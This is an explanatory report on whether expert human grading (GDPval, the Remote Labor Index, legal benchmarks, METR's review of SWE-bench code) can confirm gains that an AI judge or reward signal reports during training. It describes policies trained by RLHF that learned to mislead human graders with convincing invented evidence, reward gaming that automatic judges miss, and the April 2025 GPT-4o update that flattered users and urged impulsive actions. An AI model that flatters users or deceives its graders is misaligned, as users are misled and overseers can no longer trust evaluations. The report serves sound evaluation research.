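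Publications also use the terms loosely. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's work better, but the 39.0% they list for GPT-5 is closer to GPT-5's later win-or-tie figure of 38.8% than to its 35.5% of clear wins. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the GDPval leaderboard, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score could therefore be correctly given as 50% (wins only) or 71% (wins plus ties). For a check during training, the developer should settle the rule for ties beforehand and report wins, ties and losses separately.

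### Who graded the published results

In the first round, professionals graded seven models on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, and graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human professional's. GPT-5 reached about 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. In December 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 70.9% came from "expert human judges".

It is harder to tell who graded the 2026 models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. Beside this figure, the company describes the tasks and the reasoning effort but does not say who the graders were. It did the same in April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also gives results for two competitors' models.

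| Model | Figure published | Wins or ties | Graders named with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Professionals from the occupation |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | Expert human judges |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 70.9% | None |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | None |
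| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | None |

People may well have graded all of these results. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend grading by expert comparison, and Epoch AI describes the scoring as a blinded ranking by a domain expert. But these descriptions cover the benchmark in general and don't establish who graded GPT-5.5. A model could have produced the verdicts, since OpenAI also offers an experimental automated grader for the public tasks. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI credits human raters for a separate result, a preference for the new model's slides, but doesn't say who graded GDPval.

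The series can serve as an expert check only if experts gave the grades. Experts graded the results up to December 2025. The 2026 results should not count as expert grades until OpenAI confirms that experts gave them, because if a language model did, the rise from 71% to 85% has the weakness that an expert check is supposed to remove. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, so some of the 12-point rise between them may come from that difference.

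The official GDPval series may not continue in this form. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, have no row for GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, adapted OpenAI's dataset and reports a similarly named score, GDPval-AA v2, in Elo points, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons. Those scores cannot be used to continue the official series.

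The 2025 GDPval figures are grades of finished models, and OpenAI did not publish a training judge's score, P, for the same outputs. Without P, nobody outside the company can calculate the proxy–gold gap from these results, however good the graders were.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has people judge rougher and more varied work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include 3D product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, input files and the deliverable a paid professional produced. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that deliverable and judge whether a paying client would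 accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate, which is a win-or-tie rate in the terms used here.

*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best AI agent at launch passed on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety less than eight months later, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1%), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Out of 240 projects, the paper's rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 passes, so Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by five projects. The newer models also had better software around them, including a second AI agent that criticized each deliverable until the first had fixed it, so the rise reflects the whole system and not just the model.

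GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and in 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks contain different work, and GDPval's requests are precise and need few specialist programs. GDPval also recruits graders from the occupation in question, while the Center for AI Safety describes its own only as human evaluators. Neither percentage is an absolute measure of the model's quality, and a developer can only compare results from the same tasks, graded in the same way, at different times.

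The low scores limit the index's use as a warning system. A policy that passes six of 240 projects can lose at most six passes, however much worse its work becomes. A benchmark on which the policy already wins nearly every comparison can barely show further improvement. An expert check works best on tasks where the policy wins some comparisons and loses others.

The index also directly measures how the results change when a model replaces the human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens and inspects both deliverables, and tuned it until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3% on four earlier models. On two newer models it had not seen, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times the human rates, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how such errors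 can arise. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have shown was crude and malformed. A person finds this by opening the 3D file, but a judge that cannot reliably operate the software may not open it.

### Evaluations with expert-written criteria

A benchmark can involve many experts who never see the work it scores. In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria and a language model applies them. In PRBench, Scale AI's benchmark of legal and financial questions, professionals from those fields write the rubrics and a language model again applies them.

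| Evaluation | Who judges the output | What it is judged against | When results appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 results | Professionals from the occupation | A professional's deliverable | At model releases |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | A paid freelancer's deliverable | At major model releases |
| HealthBench | A language model | Criteria by physicians | Whenever a developer runs it |
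| PRBench | A language model | Criteria by legal and financial professionals | Whenever a developer runs it |

Only the first design yields expert grades of outputs in the full sense. People also grade the outputs in the Remote Labor Index, but they may not come from the trade. In HealthBench and PRBench, experts write the criteria and a model does the grading, so calling their scores "expert evaluation" hides the model's role.

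Expert-written criteria can still show that a policy is failing, as the physicians' criteria did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. They are also practical to run every few dozen training steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with HealthBench. But the physicians wrote them before the policy had produced anything, and a model applies them, so omissions from the rubric and errors by the judge can distort the gold measure too.

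Such criteria can miss faults like excessive length. OpenAI now reports length-adjusted scores on a version called HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra reached 63.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 60.5%. The adjustment is presumably meant to stop long answers from earning extra credit. It corrects one known habit, and each new habit would need its own correction after someone noticed it.

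## How far expert grades can be trusted

Three professionals graded each model deliverable on GDPval's public tasks, which gives one direct measure of how reliable expert verdicts are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement among the experts was 70.8%, about five points higher than agreement between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader.

### What 71% agreement implies

The team scored every pair of verdicts on the same deliverable as 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are the two verdicts on GDPval's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. A win against a tie therefore counts as half an agreement, which makes the agreement rate higher than the share of identical verdicts. In the nine invented care-plan verdicts above, agreement is 67%, but only four of the nine pairs match exactly.

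A simple model turns agreement into accuracy. Suppose that one of the two documents really is better, that each grader identifies it with the same probability q, that their errors are independent and that nobody calls a tie. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.708 gives q ≈ 0.82. (The equation has a second solution, 0.18, for graders who are usually wrong. Agreement alone can't rule it out, but common sense can.)

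Now let p be the true share of comparisons in which the policy's work is better. A grader picks the policy's work if it is better and she is right, or if it is worse and she is wrong:

observed win rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

The factor 2q − 1 is about 0.65, so observed differences are about 65% as large as the true ones. If the policy's true win rate falls from 50% to 40%, the graders record a fall from 50% to about 43.5%.

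This shrinkage can widen the proxy–gold gap even when the training judge is not at fault. If real quality and the judge's score both rise by ten points but the experts record a rise of only 6.5, the gap grows by 3.5. This is another reason to read the gap alongside the experts' own curve, since constant shrinkage cannot turn a rise into a fall.

When other professionals rated GPT-5's losing deliverables, they judged the model's work better in about 23% of cases. This is roughly the rate to expect from the agreement figure. Of 100 pairs of verdicts, about 29 conflict, and in half of those, or 14.6, the first grader chose the professional's work. GPT-5 lost about 61 of every 100 comparisons, and 14.6 out of 61 is 24%. The second round of grading thus confirms how often experts disagree but doesn't show which of them was right.

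GDPval's results show that q cannot be constant. At q = 0.82, even a model whose work was always worse would win about 18% of comparisons through grading errors, yet GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5%. Graders must be more accurate when the two documents differ greatly and less accurate when they are close. Patwardhan and colleagues report the highest agreement for the weakest models, though some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who picked the professional's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For a policy in training, comparisons get harder as its work approaches professional level, so the shrinkage may increase during the run.

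The assumption about ties matters little for GPT-5, which tied in 3.3% of comparisons. It matters more for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which tied in 21%.

The most consequential assumption is that graders make errors independently. Suppose that in a fifth of all comparisons an attractive layout misleads both graders into the same wrong choice. An overall agreement of 70.8% then requires only 76% accuracy on the remaining comparisons, and overall accuracy is 61%, instead of the 82% implied by independent errors. The agreement figure alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Adding graders would help with independent errors, since a majority of three graders at 82% is right about 92% of the time, but it would not correct an error that all graders share.

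Some disagreement between graders reflects different preferences rather than error. One nurse may want a care plan short enough for a tired patient to read, and another may want it to cover every contingency. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people might not agree on whether a finished workplace task was done well. When preferences differ in this way, a comparison has no correct verdict, and a check can at most estimate the share of professionals who would prefer the policy's version.

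### Presentation

OpenAI asked graders which document better fulfilled the request, given the reference files. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, the graders often also considered structure, style, format and aesthetics. It is hard to say how much these affected the grades, but the results by file type offer some evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files.

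The Decoder thinks layout and visual design probably influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so those tasks may have been harder for models. But task difficulty does not explain why GPT-5 led Claude by eight points on plain text and trailed it by nine on Excel files, since both models worked on the same tasks. Graders may have rewarded Claude's better-looking files, or Claude may have built better spreadsheets. OpenAI used Claude's consumer interface so that the model could use a new feature for creating files.

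The experiment in which a new prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five points is more informative, because the model itself did not change. With the new prompt, the share of runs in which the model looked at images of its own deliverables rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Some of the five points may reflect better content, since the prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct and to avoid padding. The team also had the model write four versions and a GPT-5 judge pick the best. The gain is still large for a change that involved no training. For comparison, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort improved its result by at most 6.1 points.

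Better presentation improves the work when it helps the reader use the document. An audience cannot read text that runs off the edge of a slide, and a patient finds the warning signs faster if they have their own heading. Presentation does not improve the work when it only makes the reader trust the content more, as when a neat table makes invented figures look precise. A developer can estimate how much presentation affects the grades by having experts compare some pairs of documents twice, once as delivered and once with both texts in the same plain template. If the policy's win rate rises over training only for the original files, the gain comes from presentation, and the developer can then ask the experts whether a client would value it. The plain version cannot replace the original, because layout is a large part of the work in a slide deck.

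The danger for the proxy–gold gap is a preference that the experts and the training judge share. If the judge gives extra credit for headings and tables, the policy will produce more of them. If the experts also prefer them, both scores rise and the gap stays the same, even if the advice has not improved. A recognizable house style can instead lower the experts' grades if they dislike it.

### Policies that mislead their graders

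A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a policy to convince people that its wrong answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward meant to imitate human judgments. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with the truth. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

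The team hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it without knowing which was which. Correctness barely changed in training, but approval rose:

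| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the policy defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the three to five tests the students wrote. The students were no less careful with the programs from after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests.

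Later work has undermined part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. Their full account is on ICLR Blogposts, a commentary site linked to a machine-learning conference. It explains that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the passage. A policy trained this way can learn to sound convincing without learning to answer correctly.

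Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer policy model with a longer context and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer policy model but truncated the passages again, accuracy barely improved. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, so truncation alone doesn't explain the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original paper's first author defended withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that human judges in an earlier study had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues still find the general risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

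The numbers are therefore an unreliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But they are still relevant to rewards from a model judge, because a judge can also lack information. A judge that grades care plans without seeing the patients' charts can only reward plausibility, as the reward models without the passages did. The people in the study did have the passages, but they had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen to read. The arguments that had earned a high reward persuaded them too.

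A small increase in such errors can hide a real decline. Suppose that graders recognize the policy's better work 82% of the time throughout, while their chance of preferring its worse work changes:

| Checkpoint | Policy's work truly better | Graders prefer its worse work | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 18% | 44% |
| Later, graders equally accurate | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| Later, graders somewhat easier to mislead | 30% | 27% | 44% |
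| Later, error up as much as for programs in Wen and colleagues' study | 30% | 36% | 50% |

A nine-point rise in this error rate cancels a true ten-point fall in quality, and an 18-point rise makes the expert curve go up while the work gets worse. Wen and colleagues measured verdicts on single outputs, not comparisons, so the last row shows only how much an effect of that size would matter.

GDPval's graders, whom OpenAI recruits and pays, are much better protected than the evaluators in that study. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the work. They also compared the model's version with another professional's finished version, which makes omissions easier to spot, and had to justify their choice in writing. A nurse can check every dose in a care plan against the chart in 109 minutes, but an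 accountant probably can't rebuild a financial model that took a day.

Extra time and experience should therefore lower the error rate, but neither study shows whether they keep it from rising during training. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time, and GDPval has no answer key for computing how often experts approve worse work. A developer could estimate this by planting known errors, such as a wrong dose, in some deliverables at each checkpoint and counting how many the experts find. A falling detection rate would be a reason to distrust the win rate, but a steady one would be less conclusive because the policy may make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

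### Missing context

Even an accurate grade covers only the task the expert saw, and GDPval's detailed requests mostly do not test whether a model can work out what to do. The shortened prompts, which also left out how to approach the problem and format the result, did test this. But the team ran them on an earlier version of the public tasks, so the size of the drop in GPT-5's performance on them cannot be compared with the main results.

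Newer benchmarks focus on that skill. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects of several weeks' work, with the relevant information scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Such errors are also hard for a grader to see, because she can't notice that a legal memo overlooks an email in a folder of thousands unless she knows the email exists.

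SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that GDPval is out of date and "woefully inadequate" for today's frontier models (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). It says that OpenAI designed the tasks before AI agents had really arrived, and that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake because the first large AI revenues will come from a few high-value fields. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* summarizes two further objections, that each prompt gives the model every detail it needs and that the experts agreed only 71% of the time. SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. In one finance task, an agent must find the facts of a company takeover among about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the benchmark.

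The critics are promoting a rival benchmark, GDPx. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, its tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Their objection to the choice of occupations matters little to a developer checking a policy, because a developer who trains on legal memos will commission legal tasks anyway. The objection to fully specified prompts matters a great deal, because such prompts can hide a loss of skill at finding context. GDPx is harder, but it isn't an automatic replacement, because nearly every model scored zero on its legal and finance tasks and a policy that starts at zero cannot show a decline.

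OpenAI's explanations for GDPval's limits are mostly practical. In the conference version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say that their data budget did not cover every industry or occupation, so they began with the largest. They also list the fully specified, one-shot tasks as a limitation and say they are working on more interactive ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November 2026, OpenAI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 on an internal "v2" of the benchmark. As long as the new version stays internal, outsiders can't check whether its tasks are more interactive.

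### Rare disasters

A win rate counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one. OpenAI used the label "catastrophic" only for work that would do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 3% of GPT-5's losses received this label, or roughly 2% of all its deliverables. Training could double that share without changing the win rate.

Catastrophic errors, which the win rate leaves out, can outweigh everything it measures. On GDPval's public tasks, the professional's own work costs $361 on average. If a catastrophic error costs $50,000, a 2% chance of one adds about $1,000 to the expected cost of each deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis omits such errors. Their 2% figure is also incomplete, because they asked for severity ratings only on GPT-5's losses. The model's wins may include dangerous work that a grader failed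 to notice, and so may the professionals' own deliverables. Asking experts to rate the severity of errors in both documents, as well as which one is better, would provide part of the missing data with little extra work, since they have already read them.

### Benchmark gains and use at work

If GDPval measures something that matters at work, gains on it should go along with changes in what people do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) tested this. It grouped GDPval tasks by company department and compared the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on each department's tasks with the growth in the department's share of requests sent to frontier models. The sample was users of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Across 19 departments, the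 correlation was 0.34.

The correlation of 0.34 is weak. It accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relation. The true relation could also be stronger than the estimate, because errors in measuring the gains would weaken the correlation, and each department had fewer than 12 tasks on average if OpenAI used the 220 public ones. OpenAI concludes only that benchmarks may help to forecast usage and that other factors matter too.

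A stronger correlation would still be weak evidence about overoptimization. People may send a model more requests because its work is better, or because its answers look finished and sound confident. A policy that has learned to please its graders might win over users in the same way. Better evidence would come from what happens to the work later, such as how often a supervisor sends a memo back or a pharmacist corrects a care plan.

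## Cases in which experts graded work that had scored well automatically

A direct test of whether a gain in a model judge's score is real would compare a policy before and after training against that judge. Both versions would do the same professional tasks, and people from the occupation would compare the results blind. If the judge's score had risen and the professionals also preferred the trained version, at least part of the gain would be real. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020, with labelers comparing summaries of Reddit posts. Mahmoud and colleagues ran one in 2026 with a panel of language models, which mostly reversed its verdict when it judged without the rubric. The cases below used qualified people as judges, but each lacks another part of this design. In some, the reward did not come from a model judge. In others, the experts never saw the untrained version, and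 in one, the automatic score was a test suite.

### Legal models before and after training

The direct test looks feasible in law, where companies train policies on legal tasks with rubrics and also ask lawyers to compare outputs. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. In each task, the agent must search a closed set of firm templates, emails and other documents, which Harvey calls a client matter, and turn them into a finished piece of legal work. In one task, the agent writes a report for an acquisition team on which of the target company's contracts have special terms that apply when the company changes hands. Experts wrote the rubrics, language models from several families apply them, and the agent passes a task only if its work meets every required criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra,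 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the models tested, passing 7.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%.

Harvey has since trained its own model, Tenet, for this kind of work. It applied reinforcement learning to the open model Kimi K3, working with Fireworks AI, which provides the training infrastructure. According to Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work*, Tenet completed almost twice as many LAB tasks kept out of training as Kimi K3 did. It also did better on agent benchmarks not used in its training and did not do significantly worse on tests of legal knowledge.

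These are automatic scores. The held-out tasks make it unlikely that the policy merely memorized its training tasks, but a judge that scores some habit too highly will do the same on new tasks. The gains on other benchmarks are better evidence, because a trick that works on one grader may not work on another. Harvey also had human experts build training data and review machine-written data, which brought expert judgment into the training but is not an expert evaluation of the result.

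Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute*, which describes a training project with another partner, warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the rubric or the harness (the software through which the agent reads files and writes documents). The team therefore analyzed its grader and ran consistency checks. These checks can reduce the grader's errors but not omissions from the rubric.

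*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes Harvey's system for collecting lawyers' preferences. Lawyers look at two outputs for the same task, pick one or declare no preference, and explain their choice. Between three and ten lawyers review each pair, and Harvey collects tens of thousands of votes a month. By Harvey's calculation, five lawyers comparing five systems on 100 tasks cast 5,000 votes, because five systems form ten pairs. Comparing only Tenet with Kimi K3 would take 500 votes. The results published in November 2025 compare Harvey's product with its predecessors and with leading models. Because they compare whole products, they do not isolate the effect of training on a judged reward.

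Other companies may run such comparisons without publishing much about them. Thomson Reuters built two legal models from open Qwen models in three months, and its *Thomson Technical Report* lists human testing among the development steps, along with several changes to the reward design.

OpenAI and Harvey built a custom version of GPT-4 by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of US case law (a token is a word or part of one). Attorneys at ten of the largest law firms compared its answers side by side with GPT-4's answers to the same questions, and they preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses. The comparison has the before-and-after design that the direct test needs. However, OpenAI describes the training in terms of added case law and does not mention a judge's score, so the result is only weak evidence on whether gains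 on a judged reward hold up. It does show that lawyers can detect a large improvement when they read two answers side by side.

Experts may miss differences in quality with one grading method that they would detect with another. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had practicing attorneys, some of them at major US firms, grade work on 30 legal tasks in two ways. They scored outputs against rubrics (1,539 scores) and chose between pairs of outputs (1,530 choices). Language models had written the outputs at three deliberately different levels of quality, so the researchers knew which order the grades should produce. They compared the grades with that order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for a random one. The correlation averaged 0.908 for the pairwise choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Language models that graded the same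 work showed the same pattern.

These lawyers could tell which memo was better, but their rubric scores did only a little better than chance. The rubrics may have left out what separated good work from bad, or some lawyers may have applied them more strictly than others, which wouldn't affect a side-by-side choice. Either way, a developer who only asks experts to score work with the training rubric could miss a decline that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. But outputs made to differ in quality are probably easier to rank than outputs from two neighboring checkpoints, so 0.908 is likely optimistic for a check during training.

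### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

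A small shift in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.67, and every update pushes the policy towards flattery.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations on fixed datasets, safety tests, a small trial with real users, and hands-on sessions with internal experts. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the experts said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about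 its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as a problem.

OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get, so its good result was weak evidence that the model's work had improved.

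The decision is easier to understand given how many signals a company checks before a release. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds, and notes that it can be hard to say exactly what is wrong with an odd model. If a company watches 100 independent signals and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about five will look bad even for a good model. A team that stopped for every vague doubt would rarely release anything. The experts gave no number or specific complaint to support their doubt, so nobody could weigh it against the trial.

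A graded comparison would have given them both, but only if it covered the right kind of conversation. Professionals who compared spreadsheets and care plans would probably have missed the harm, which appeared when users brought their doubts, anger or personal decisions to the model. OpenAI says it had not focused enough on how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They were qualified to judge the model's manner, but not to judge its work as a professional from an outside occupation, such as a nurse, would.

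The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no scores for the tests or the trial. It also doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal, so that signal's exact effect is uncertain. The order of events is clearer. The model did well on the automatic measures and with users, some experts had doubts, and the experts turned out to be right.

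### Lawyers, hallucinations and a stricter legal score

Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the experts who graded legal work could say what was wrong. Artificial Analysis had launched its own version of LAB in July 2026 with the all-pass rule, under which a task earns credit only if every criterion is met. At launch, it reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks, and that 13 of the 28 models passed none. Such a large difference is normal under this rule. If a task had 30 criteria and a model had an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 30 about 14% of the time.

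Even this strict rule doesn't cover anything outside the rubric. A memo can contain every required finding and still describe a termination clause that isn't in the contract. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that such invented statements, called hallucinations, were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers prefer. The two companies therefore began checking every deliverable against the task's source documents. A task scores zero if the check finds a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Smaller errors are counted separately and do not affect the score.

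Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rule in full. Three language models grade each of the 120 tasks, and the task's score is the share of them that find every criterion met. If two of the three do, the task earns 0.67, and one invented clause reduces that to zero. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Some of the results, in order of the criteria met:

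| Model, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Among the 15 highest-scoring entries, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also had the most material hallucinations. It would rank first by criteria met, but the new score puts it tenth, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 5.4 points lower on criteria met but hardly ever invented anything. The two models' new scores differ by one verdict out of 360, with three judges grading each of 120 tasks.

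These figures don't show how much the check changed any model's score. Version 1.1 also introduced new tasks and judges, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from version 1.1 with those from version 1.0. The leaderboard doesn't list what each model would have scored without the check.

The evidence from the lawyers is thinner still. Artificial Analysis gives no figures for Harvey's studies, neither the number of lawyers nor how often a hallucination changed their preference. The studies may have used Harvey's voting system, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say. Without the figures, readers can't tell whether a score of zero matches what lawyers think such work is worth. A lawyer might prefer a thorough memo with one invented clause to a short one that misses the main risk in the deal. But she would have to check every clause to find the invented one, so the memo would save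 her little time.

The zero rule also prevents easy points elsewhere from making up for an invented clause, as they could in a weighted sum. Some faults will still get through. In a marketing article for its own legal AI, Thomson Reuters (2026) points out that an answer can cite a real authority that does not support the point it is cited for, and that scores built only on yes-or-no criteria can hide such failures. Version 1.1 compares the work with the documents supplied for the task, so it may miss a misused court decision that is not among them.

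### Code that passed its tests

Software is an analogous case, though its automatic scores usually come from running tests, not from a model judge that could be persuaded. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and an AI agent solves one if its change to the code passes the project's tests. The maintainers, the developers who look after the code, decide whether the project accepts a change, and they may reject one that passes.

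METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The projects were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. If they wanted revisions, they said whether the main reason was that the change failed at its core function, broke other code or was of poor quality.

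Maintainers sometimes reject people's code too, so METR mixed in changes written by humans and used their acceptance rate as a baseline. If maintainers hypothetically accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI's, the AI would have done half as well as people, and its 65% rejection rate alone would overstate its shortfall. The same precaution would help in a check on a policy. Graders could score the same few professional deliverables at every checkpoint, which would show whether they had become stricter.

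According to daily.dev's summary of METR's study, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for strictness. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share rejected at between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

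A test suite applies its criteria without error, so judge error is practically zero here, and the whole gap between test scores and expert grades comes from what the tests leave out.

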